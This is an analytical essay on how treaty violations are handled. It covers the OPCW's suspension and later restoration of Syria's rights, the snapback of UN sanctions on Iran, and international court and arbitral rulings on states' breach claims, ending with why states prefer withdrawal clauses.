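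A government that doubts another's compliance can first ask it for an explanation. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the other state ten days to answer. If the request goes through the Executive Council and the answer is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask the Director-General to form a group of experts to examine the available data and report the facts. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the government can request a special session of the Conference. The two sides in the INF dispute, by contrast, had no independent experts to consult.

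Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. A state with only a few allies on the Council therefore cannot block an inspection, though it may shield sensitive installations that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Afterwards the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether a violation occurred and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

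Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out the penalties, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces it in *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. The Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, the Conference may, on the Council's recommendation, restrict or suspend the state's rights under the Convention until it takes the necessary action. When a banned activity could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may also recommend collective measures to the members. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

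The OPCW cannot expel a member, as Syria Direct explains. This limit is sensible because an expelled state would no longer have to admit the organisation's inspectors. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes the aim of the sanctions as restoring compliance as soon as possible.

### The findings against Syria

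Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under Western pressure over poison gas attacks on opponents of President Bashar al-Assad. It declared 27 production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of all of them, according to the OPCW (2026). But the OPCW's Secretariat could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and the attacks continued. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible for several, including a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The investigation's mandate ended that November. In June 2018 the Conference told the Secretariat to identify the perpetrators of such attacks, and a year later the Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team.

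OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) summarizes the team's first report, published in April 2020, which covered three attacks on Ltamenah, in the Hama countryside, in March 2017. On 24 and 30 March, a Syrian Su-22 aircraft dropped a bomb containing sarin, affecting at least 16 people the first time and 60 the second. On 25 March, a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital, affecting at least 30. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible. That is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, but the team had enough detail to identify the air bases and the type of bomb, the M4000.

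In July 2020 the Executive Council also concluded that if Syria had used these weapons in 2017, its claim to have declared and destroyed its whole arsenal could not be true. The Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any it still had, and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this.

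### The vote of April 2021 and its effects

On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote in the Conference and the Council, to stand for election to the Council, and to hold office in any of the organisation's bodies. Quinn and Masterson (2021) note in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* that the OPCW, founded in 1997, had never before suspended a member's rights.

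The decision needed a two-thirds majority. DW's *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog* gives the result as 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Since 87 is slightly less than two-thirds of the 136 countries taking part, the motion passed only because abstentions did not count. Russia complained in the Security Council that Western governments had broken with the OPCW's practice of deciding by consensus, according to a United Nations meeting record. The voting rule mattered because Russia, which could veto a Security Council resolution against its ally Syria, had only one vote at the OPCW.

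An AFP report carried by SpaceWar called the penalty largely symbolic, although it was the organisation's maximum punishment. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and that it still had to declare its weapons, destroy them and admit inspectors.

It also did little to change the Assad government's behaviour. A government willing to use sarin was unlikely to give it up to regain its vote. Syria had warned that the decision would affect its work with the OPCW, and it never completed the three measures. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* reports a statement by the new government's envoy in The Hague that the most recent documented chemical attack took place on 5 December 2024, days before Assad fell. The envoy has a reason to blame the old government, but the OPCW's Executive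 Council makes a similar complaint in *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), which refers to more than 11 years of obstruction by the former government. Syria had no vote for the last three and a half of those years.

### Syria after Assad

The change of government did not alter Syria's obligations, because the same state remained a member of the Convention. But the new authorities opened sites and records that their predecessors had closed. Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions, according to Newsday. The following month Syria declared another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites.

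The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records the American delegate telling the Security Council in September 2026 that the munitions awaiting destruction included M4000 bombs, the type investigators had identified at Ltamenah. This strongly supports the OPCW Executive Council's 2020 conclusion that Syria had hidden part of its arsenal. In August, inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that the OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, described "important progress" to the Conference on 24 November.

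Syria got its rights back before it had met the original condition. In 2021 the Conference decided to restore them once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three measures. It later authorized the Executive Council to restore them "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that the Secretariat had raised were still unresolved on 29 June 2026. The Council restored the rights by consensus on 9 July, on a draft with 67 sponsors. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) gives the OPCW's reasons. Russia welcomed the decision but blamed the Secretariat for years of delay.

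The Conference was probably right to relax its condition. The outstanding questions may take years to answer, and a government that was helping inspectors did not deserve to remain under a penalty for its predecessor's violations. But the next violator can also hope to regain its rights early, despite what the Conference wrote about precedent.

The suspension may have encouraged some of the cooperation, since the new government pressed to have its rights restored without waiting for the next annual session. But the government also wanted to keep the weapons out of other hands and rebuild relations with the West, and these look like larger motives.

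### How the Iran deal reversed the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a set of political commitments among Iran, the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union, not a treaty. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others lifted sanctions. Article 60 therefore did not apply to a violation of the deal, and the United States did not need a withdrawal clause to leave in May 2018. The legal force came from Security Council resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The resolution ended earlier UN sanctions on Iran but set out a "snapback" procedure for restoring them.

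The Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any permanent member can veto them. Russia or China could thus have protected Iran from new sanctions indefinitely. Snapback avoided this by changing the question on which the Council voted:

1. A participant notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
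2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one. NUFDI's *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August*, from an Iranian-American advocacy group, describes this step.
3. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution within thirty days of the notification, the old sanctions return automatically.

The resolution would keep sanctions off, so a veto would bring them back. Either France or Britain could therefore restore the sanctions alone by filing a complaint and vetoing any resolution to continue the relief. Germany could also file a complaint but had no veto.

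The restored measures included a demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment, a ban on developing missiles able to carry nuclear weapons, travel bans, and asset freezes.

### The European complaint of 2025

France, Germany and Britain filed their complaint with the Council on 28 August 2025. Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward (2025) forwarded it on behalf of the three foreign ministers in *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*. The deal had limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. By May 2025 Iran had about 8,400 kilograms, including 409 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Those 409 kilograms were more than nine times the amount at which the IAEA says it can no longer rule out the making of a bomb. The complaint also accused Iran of ending the extra inspections it had accepted under the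 deal. In a joint statement published by the German Foreign Office, the three governments added that the IAEA could not account for the highly enriched uranium.

The three governments had little time because resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October. They had offered to extend it if Iran took certain steps, but said Iran had neither resumed complying with its IAEA obligations nor returned to negotiations.

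South Korea, which held the Council presidency, put the required resolution to a vote on 19 September. Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that only Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan supported continued relief. Nine members voted against and two abstained. Russia and China had also drafted a six-month extension, which Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) described when the complaint arrived. The Council rejected an extension by the same margin on 26 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September GMT.

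Relief fell five votes short, so no one needed to veto it. The reversed procedure was still decisive, because under the ordinary procedure Russia and China could have vetoed sanctions even if nine members had voted for them.

### Russia's and China's objections

Russia argued that the complaint was void, mainly because the Europeans had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure. Polyanskiy (2025) passed this objection to the Council in *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*. Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a complaint was supposed to go first to a Joint Commission of the participants. Russia said the commission had never met to consider the European complaint of January 2020. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) also said that the notification violated the dispute procedure. According to the Russian letter, China had presented extensive arguments of its own against the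 Europeans' claim.

The European record undercuts much of this objection. The deal's coordinator acknowledged the referral on the day the three governments made it. The Joint Commission followed up with a meeting on 26 February 2020 and discussed Iran's nuclear commitments again at later meetings. Russia's objection is stronger on how the process ended, since the Europeans describe years of meetings but no formal conclusion. But they say paragraph 10 of resolution 2231 only *encourages* participants to settle disputes through the deal's procedures. If that is right, an unfinished dispute procedure would not clearly invalidate a complaint to the Council.

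Russia also argued that the Europeans had lost the right to complain because they had broken the deal themselves, by going along with American sanctions and by keeping their own after October 2023, when the deal required them to lift more. Russia's delegate called the three governments "chronic violators" before the September vote, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The Europeans replied that they had consistently upheld their commitments, but their letter did not address the sanctions they had kept.

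This objection is stronger on fairness than on the text of resolution 2231. The United States abandoned the deal first, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later. The UK government argued that the resolution required only a complaint from one participant about another's non-performance. It did not expressly require the complaining state to have complied itself. Russia therefore had to rely on the general idea that a state should not benefit from an agreement it has broken, and no court or neutral body was assigned to decide whether that idea applied.

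### The restored sanctions in 2026

Russia and China still treat the snapback as invalid. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for nuclear non-compliance. The next day both countries opposed an attempt to reactivate the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September. The vote was 11 to 2, with two abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Russia argued that resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the matter, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious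 session* (2026).

The sanctions remain in force, as i24NEWS's *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran* (2026) noted, but governments that reject them are unlikely to enforce them. Snapback reversed the veto only for the decision to restore sanctions. The Council needed a new resolution under its ordinary rules to keep experts monitoring the sanctions, and Russia and China vetoed it.

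### Comparing the two procedures

| | Chemical Weapons Convention: Syria | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The Conference, on the Executive Council's recommendation | One participant starts the process; the Security Council can stop it |
| **Majority** | Two-thirds of those voting for or against, to *impose* the penalty | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto, to *prevent* the penalty |
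| **Speed** | About a year from the investigators' report, and four years from the attacks | Thirty days from the complaint to the Council, but more than five years from the first European referral |
| **Findings** | A dedicated team investigated and named the perpetrator | The IAEA reported the facts; no body had to rule on them |
| **Penalty** | Loss of votes and offices | Return of UN sanctions |
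| **The accused afterwards** | Still a member of the Convention, with all its obligations | Still in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but without the deal's sanctions relief |

Snapback was fast, but it did not require proof. Syria's accusers had to persuade most of the voting members, and did so with a detailed investigation. Iran's accusers only had to state their belief that Iran had violated its commitments and wait, which left Russia and China free to deny that the penalty had any legal effect. The evidence against Iran was good because the IAEA had measured the uranium. With weaker evidence, the same procedure would have let a single government impose sanctions on a false charge.

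Snapback would also be hard to copy, because it depended on old sanctions that the Council had already agreed on and could revive without negotiating new ones. It could work only once, because after the sanctions returned the participants had no more relief to take away. The OPCW's penalty is weaker, but its members can impose it again if Syria stops cooperating.

A state's legal obligations after a penalty matter most if its policy later changes. In 2025 inspectors could return to Syria's suspected sites under a treaty that had bound the country throughout. A future Iranian government that wanted to cooperate would still have to accept IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would have to renegotiate the nuclear deal's tighter limits.

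## Breach claims before international courts

No court ruled on any of the treaty suspensions described so far, so the states that announced them never had to prove their accusations. In four other disputes, judges or arbitrators examined a state's claim that another party's breach had released it from a treaty, and the claiming state lost each time. In the earliest dispute, the state lost only on jurisdiction. If a state loses on the claim itself, the treaty was binding all along, so anything the state did in the belief that it was free may have been a violation.

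### The 1971 hijacking and the survival of dispute clauses

Hijackers took an Indian airliner to Lahore, Pakistan, on 30 January 1971, and within three days the aircraft had been destroyed, according to pleadings published by the International Court of Justice (1972). India held Pakistan responsible and closed its airspace to Pakistani civil aircraft on 4 February. At the time, Pakistan included what is now Bangladesh, on the other side of India, so the ban cut the direct air route between the country's two halves.

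Pakistan complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the body that oversees the 1944 Chicago Convention. The Convention and a related transit agreement gave Pakistani aircraft the right to cross India without prior permission. They also let the Council decide any disagreement over their "interpretation or application", subject to appeal to the International Court of Justice.

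India replied that the Council had no jurisdiction. It argued that Pakistan's part in the hijacking was a material breach, which entitled India under general international law to suspend or end both treaties, and that nobody could interpret or apply treaties that no longer operated between the two countries. India also claimed that the treaties had lapsed during the war of 1965 and that a special arrangement had replaced them. The Council decided to hear the case anyway, and India appealed.

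In *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (1972), the International Court of Justice ruled against India by fourteen votes to two. It held that a state cannot defeat a treaty's dispute clause by alleging, without proof, that the treaty no longer operates. Otherwise dispute clauses would become "potentially a dead letter", because a state could declare a treaty suspended, argue that the dispute clause had lapsed with the rest of the treaty, and so prevent anyone from examining whether the suspension was valid.

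The rule also allows a state that has suspended a treaty to ask a court to confirm that it was right to do so. Pakistan had argued that India could not appeal under treaties that India considered suspended. The Court rejected this too, because a state must be able to use a dispute clause without conceding that the treaty is in force.

India's breach claim even strengthened the case for the Council's jurisdiction, because deciding whether Pakistan had violated an essential provision, as Article 60 requires, meant interpreting the treaties to identify the provision at stake. In its notes of February 1971, India accused Pakistan of violating "all norms of international behaviour" and acting against the Convention's principles, but it named no article of the Convention, which made that provision harder to identify.

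The Court did not decide whether Pakistan had breached the treaties. Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the judges, had wanted in 1957 to require a state to offer to go to a tribunal before it could terminate a treaty for breach. The 1972 ruling achieves a small part of that. It cannot make a state accept a tribunal, but it prevents a state that has already accepted one from escaping it by suspending the treaty.

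According to SCC Online, the Court relied on the ruling again when Qatar complained to the ICAO Council about neighbours that had closed their airspace to its aircraft. The Court let the Council hear the complaint even though those states had defended the closures as countermeasures.

### Hungary's premature termination of the Danube treaty

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and power plants on the Danube, with plants at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Nagymaros, in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 after protests about the environmental damage, and later abandoned its part of the project. Czechoslovakia had already built much of its part. In November 1991 it started on a substitute called Variant C, which would dam the river on Czechoslovak territory and divert most of the water into its own canal.

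On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. Czechoslovakia diverted the river that October. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and in 1993 Hungary and Slovakia jointly took the case to the International Court of Justice.

Hungary offered several grounds for ending the treaty, including a fundamental change of circumstances and Czechoslovakia's material breach. The International Court of Justice rejected them all in *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). The material breach claim failed partly because Hungary gave notice too early. The Court held that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to build Variant C but not to put it into operation, so the breach occurred in October 1992, five months after Hungary's notice. Although Hungary could foresee the breach, Czechoslovakia's preparations did not themselves amount to one. American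 officials had disagreed over a similar question in 1988 concerning the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar.

Hungary had also given only six days' notice. The Court noted that both countries accepted that Articles 65 to 67 of the Vienna Convention, which cover notice, objections and the formal instrument of termination, "at least generally reflect customary international law". It added that these articles contain procedural principles based on the duty to act in good faith. It did not set a minimum notice period, because the right length varies from case to case and the parties should settle it by negotiation.

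This passage is the best judicial support for the view that states outside the Convention, such as the United States in the INF dispute, must follow some procedure. But the Court was recording a point on which Hungary and Slovakia agreed, rather than ruling on a contested one. The passage supports a customary duty to give reasonable notice much more strongly than it supports a fixed three-month period.

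The last obstacle was Hungary's own conduct. Czechoslovakia had resorted to Variant C because Hungary had unlawfully abandoned the joint project. The Court considered that Hungary had thereby "prejudiced its right to terminate", and would have lost even if Czechoslovakia had diverted the river before Hungary gave notice of termination. It applied an older principle that a party cannot complain of another's failure to perform if its own illegal act caused that failure. The principle bars a claim only when the claimant's violation led to the one it complains about, so a state need not be blameless to invoke a breach.

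The Court also held that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify terminating it. Hungary had accused Czechoslovakia of violating other treaties and general international law as well. Such violations might justify countermeasures, but they were not grounds for terminating the 1977 treaty.

Slovakia did not win outright either. It defended Variant C as a countermeasure, but the Court found the diversion disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river. Both sides had broken the treaty, yet it remained in force and still bound Hungary, which had treated it as terminated for five years. The judges refused to let mutual violations end an agreement that the parties had largely carried out at great cost, and told the two governments to negotiate.

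### Greece's defence in the NATO membership case

Greece and its northern neighbour, now North Macedonia, long disagreed over the name "Macedonia". In an interim accord of September 1995, Greece promised not to object if the neighbour applied to join international organizations under a provisional name, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". The neighbour promised to stop using an ancient sun symbol, which had appeared on its flag and which Greece considered part of its own heritage. At a NATO summit in April 2008, Greece opposed inviting the country to join. NATO decides by consensus, so it did not invite the country, which sued Greece that November.

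Greece mainly denied having broken the accord. As a fallback, it said that its neighbour's violations excused anything it had done. It put this argument in three legal forms:

- the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the contract law defence based on the other side's non-performance;
- a response to material breach under the law of treaties;
- a countermeasure.

The International Court of Justice (2011) rejected all three of Greece's defences. Greece had alleged a series of violations, but the judges found only one, a display of the banned symbol in 2004, and did not consider it a material breach. Greece also failed to show that its conduct in 2008 was a response to that display. The countermeasure defence failed because Greece's neighbour had stopped using the symbol in 2004, so there was no continuing violation to correct. In his separate opinion in *Application of Interim Accord*, Simma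 (2011) agreed with this outcome and stressed that the violation was isolated and had ended after Greece complained.

The judges did not decide whether the contract law defence exists in international law, because Greece had not met its own proposed conditions for using it. Hagiwara's explanation of Russia's 2019 suspension of the INF Treaty relies on that defence, which the Court has still not recognised.

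Requiring a link between the breach and the response addresses Waldock's worry about pretexts. A government that acted for other reasons cannot justify itself later by finding a violation in the record. A government that is responding to a breach can protect itself by naming the breach when it responds and by responding reasonably soon.

The ruling had few consequences for Greece. The International Court of Justice declared that Greece had violated the accord but refused to order it not to do so again, as tportal's *ICJ* (2011) reported. North Macedonia joined NATO only in 2020, after agreeing with Greece to change its name.

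### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which the World Bank helped to negotiate, gives India the use of three eastern rivers and Pakistan the use of three western ones. India may use the western rivers in limited ways, including for hydroelectric plants that store little water. The treaty has no withdrawal clause, and under Article XII(4) it continues until the two governments end it by a new, ratified treaty. In a dispute, either side can take certain technical questions to an engineer known as the neutral expert, and any question to an arbitral court of lawyers and engineers.

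On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in India-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and announced the next day that it would hold the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. In a letter of 24 April, India argued that population changes and the need for clean energy had altered the circumstances in which the two countries made the treaty, that terrorism had prevented India from making full use of its rights, and that Pakistan had broken the treaty by refusing to negotiate changes to it. Indian officials later added that Pakistan had obstructed Indian projects with constant legal challenges.

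Pakistan denied the accusations and replied on 8 May that "abeyance" was not a term of international law, and that India could take any claim of breach to arbitration under the treaty. India did not do so. It also left its legal position vague by not citing the rules on suspension or countermeasures. An article on the website of the Embassy of India, Thimphu (2026) later argued from Article 60 but noted that neither country has joined the Vienna Convention. India's political purpose was clearer. Ajay Bisaria, a former Indian high commissioner to Pakistan, told DW that abeyance gave India a new lever against cross-border terrorism.

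#### The 2025 ruling on jurisdiction

An arbitral court was already hearing a case between Pakistan and India when India made its announcement. Pakistan had started the case in August 2016 over the design of two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. India wanted a neutral expert to handle it instead, and in 2022 the World Bank set up both procedures. India has refused to take part in the arbitration ever since.

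India's objection has some basis in the treaty's text. SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty* quotes Article IX(6), under which the provisions on arbitration do not apply to a difference "while it is being dealt with by a neutral expert". But Pakistan requested arbitration before India asked for an expert, and the treaty lets the arbitral court decide its own competence. The court ruled in 2023 that it could proceed. The objection is even weaker when applied to the abeyance, because the expert was examining the design of the plants and had no power to decide whether the treaty was in force.

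After India's announcement, the arbitrators asked both governments whether it affected the case, and only Pakistan answered. In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025), issued on 27 June, the arbitrators held that the announcement did not affect the case. A tribunal's jurisdiction depends on the situation when the case begins, so nothing India did in 2025 could remove jurisdiction established in 2016. The arbitrators also quoted at length from the 1972 judgment against India and applied its rule.

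In another arbitration, Croatia tried to end its arbitration agreement with Slovenia after the case had begun. That tribunal also relied on the 1972 judgment and continued the proceedings.

The June award left open what "abeyance" meant and whether a breach by Pakistan could justify it. India still rejected the award and called the court's awards "illegal and per se void", according to Dawn's *The Hague court delivers major blow to India’s IWT suspension* (2025).

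#### The 2026 ruling on the treaty's status

The arbitrators returned to the design of the plants and ruled in August 2025 that India must generally let the western rivers flow to Pakistan, with narrow exceptions. In May 2026 they ruled on how to calculate the amount of water a plant may store, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). Pakistan had also asked them to decide whether the treaty was still in force. They held a three-day hearing in April 2026, and India did not respond to its invitation, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026).

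On 31 August 2026, a tribunal in The Hague ruled unanimously that India's decision to hold the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance had no legal effect and that the treaty remained fully in force. India had filed nothing, so the tribunal took India's arguments from its letters and public statements. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out the tribunal's reasoning.

They first dismissed the argument that sovereignty entitled India to act as it did, since no rule lets a state suspend a treaty on that ground. They then considered India's three claims of breach. Refusing to negotiate amendments would not have breached the treaty, which does not require such negotiations, and the correspondence showed that Pakistan had been willing to talk. Objecting to Indian projects was not a breach either, because the treaty gives Pakistan the right to object and to seek arbitration.

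The accusation of terrorism was the most serious. The arbitrators held that even if it was true, it was not a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of rivers. They also found no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building plants on the western rivers, where it has built many. This follows the rule in the Danube case that only a breach of the treaty itself counts. South Asian Voices (2025) had identified the same weakness in India's position within weeks of its announcement. An appeal to the goodwill mentioned in the treaty's preamble would be no more convincing than Russia's reliance on the preamble of New START.

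The arbitrators also rejected India's other possible grounds. They found that the changes in population, energy needs, technology and climate were foreseeable in 1960, were not central to the parties' consent or did not radically alter India's obligations. The two countries were not in armed conflict at the time of the ruling, and the treaty was of a kind that stays in force during armed conflict, as it had in several earlier wars.

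A countermeasure would have suited the terrorism charge best, because it can respond to a violation of any international obligation. The arbitrators held that the abeyance did not qualify as one because it would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent the treaty from resuming and disable the dispute procedures. A narrower measure that did not affect arbitration might have had a better chance, though India would still have had to prove that Pakistan was responsible.

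The arbitrators also issued interim orders about the Ratle plant. India may not pour concrete for the dam wall or the power intake above specified heights until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which is due around July 2027. It must also report changes to its construction schedule. The arbitrators refused two further requests from Pakistan, including one to order India to return to full compliance while they considered the treaty's status, according to Nukta's *Hague court tells India to abide by Indus Waters Treaty* (2026).

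India rejected the ruling the same day. According to The Hitavada's *India rejects IWT 'award' by 'illegal' Court of Arbitration* (2026), its foreign ministry said that the abeyance remained in force and that the court's rulings would not affect Indian projects. India was also still withholding river data that it owes under the treaty, according to *Hague court upends India's IWT move* (Bhutta, 2026). Jamaat Ali Shah, Pakistan's former Indus waters commissioner, told the same newspaper that international lenders could put pressure on India, but conceded that India was paying for its dams itself. *Beyond abeyance* (Ali, 2026) describes the treaty as legally in force but increasingly dysfunctional.

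The ruling still changed India's legal position. India could previously present the legality of the abeyance as an open question, but the body that the treaty empowers to decide now considers each failure to send data a violation for which Pakistan can claim reparation.

### What a breach claim has to prove

Together, the Danube, NATO and Indus rulings set fairly clear requirements. The 2019 US suspension of the INF Treaty would have met most of them.

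| Requirement | Claim that failed it | The American claim against Russia |
|---|---|---|
| **The violation is of the treaty in question** | India's, over terrorism | The accusation concerned the treaty's missile ban |
| **It is material** | Greece's, over one display of a symbol | The ban was the treaty's central purpose |
| **It has already happened** | Hungary's, five months early | The alleged tests were about ten years old |
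| **The response answers it** | Greece's, four years late | The United States named the violation when it suspended, though President Trump had also cited China |
| **The claimant's own violation did not cause it** | Hungary's, after it abandoned the project | Russia would have had to prove a counter-charge and show that it led to the 9M729 |
| **Notice is reasonable** | Hungary's, at six days | Sixty days, after more than four years of public complaints |

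Proving the breach would have been harder, because the International Court of Justice expects a party to prove the facts it asserts. The United States would have had to show its secret evidence about the missile tests to the judges, and therefore to Russia, or risk losing a claim that was probably true.

The United States did not face this choice because no court had jurisdiction. The ABM, INF, CFE and New START treaties sent disputes only to the parties' own commissions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provision for going to court, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can take a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. An accuser cannot rely on the Court's general jurisdiction either, because the United States stopped accepting it in 1986 and Russia has never accepted it.

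The 1972 rule therefore helps little in most arms control disputes, because it preserves a court's jurisdiction only where a treaty has granted it. Two governments can still refer a dispute to the Court by special agreement, as Hungary and Slovakia did. But a state that knows it has cheated will not consent, and neither will an accuser whose case depends on intelligence it wants to keep secret.

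## Why states choose withdrawal over breach procedures

States generally do not respond to a violation by withdrawing. In the disputes described so far, states used withdrawal clauses four times. Only the United States, in 2019, gave another party's violation as its reason, and it also suspended the INF Treaty for material breach on the day it invoked the clause. States claimed a breach more often than they withdrew, but few of those claiming one wanted a neutral body to judge the claim.

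| Case | Violation alleged | Route taken | Breach formally invoked? | Did anyone review it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ABM Treaty: United States, 1983–1989** | A misplaced Soviet radar | Protest, then a threat to declare a material breach | No | Only the parties' own commission | The Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| **ABM Treaty: United States, 2001** | None | Withdrawal | No | No | The treaty ended in 2002 |
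| **INF Treaty: United States, 2018–2019** | A banned Russian missile | Suspension and withdrawal | Yes | Only the parties' own commission | The treaty ended in 2019 |
| **INF Treaty: Russia, 2019** | American drones, target missiles and launchers | Suspension | Not clearly | No neutral body | The treaty ended in 2019 |
| **CFE Treaty: Russia, 2007** | Mostly none; Russia objected to NATO's enlargement | Suspension, then withdrawal in 2023 | No | No | Russia left after sixteen years |
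| **CFE Treaty: NATO members, 2011 and 2023** | Russia's refusal of data and inspections | Withheld data from Russia, later suspended | No | No | A suspension with no end date |
| **New START: Russia, 2023** | American weapon conversions and other conduct | Suspension | Yes | No | The treaty expired in 2026 |
| **New START: United States, 2023** | Russia's refusal of data and inspections | Countermeasures | No | No | Russia did not resume |
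| **NPT: North Korea, 1993–2003** | None that broke the treaty; inspectors suspected North Korea itself | Withdrawal | No | The Security Council discussed it | Its status is unsettled |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention: members against Syria, 2021** | Sarin and chlorine attacks | The treaty's own penalty | No | Investigators, then the members | Syria lost its vote until 2026 |
| **Iran nuclear deal: European states, 2025** | Excess enriched uranium | Snapback of sanctions | No; the deal was not a treaty | The IAEA reported the facts | UN sanctions returned |
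| **Aviation treaties: India, 1971** | Pakistan's alleged part in a hijacking | Suspension | Yes | A court, on jurisdiction only | India lost its appeal |
| **Danube treaty: Hungary, 1992** | Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river | Termination | Yes | International Court of Justice | The treaty stayed in force |
| **Accord with North Macedonia: Greece, 2008** | Use of a banned symbol, among others | Opposed its neighbour's entry to NATO | Only later, in court | International Court of Justice | The defence failed |
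| **Indus Waters Treaty: India, 2025** | Terrorism and refusal to renegotiate | "Abeyance" | Alleged without citing Article 60 | Arbitrators | No legal effect, but India continues |

These disputes are well documented but not a representative sample, so the number of rows of each kind means little. Among them, every state that permanently left an arms control treaty used the withdrawal clause, and no state succeeded in ending a treaty for breach. Governments readily alleged breaches but avoided the Vienna Convention's procedure for testing them, and none of the disputes went to the conciliation commission that Article 66 offers.

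### Secret evidence

A government that cannot publish its proof of a violation has a reason to prefer withdrawal, which requires no proof. The INF dispute does not clearly support this explanation, because the United States declared a material breach without publishing its proof, and no court had jurisdiction to demand it.

Secret evidence doesn't explain why a state would withdraw from a treaty, though it is a good reason to stay out of court. The United States did not invoke Article 60 even when its evidence was good. It never declared the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach, and it responded to Russia's open refusal of New START inspections with countermeasures.

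### Avoiding review

Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that withdrawal protects a state in ways that a breach does not. After a valid withdrawal, a tribunal created by the treaty cannot judge the state's later conduct, and the treaty's own sanctions no longer apply to the state. The remaining parties also have no new breach that would justify suspending their own obligations. Germany, Italy and Japan left the League of Nations before the Second World War and so avoided even the mild sanctions the League had tried to impose.

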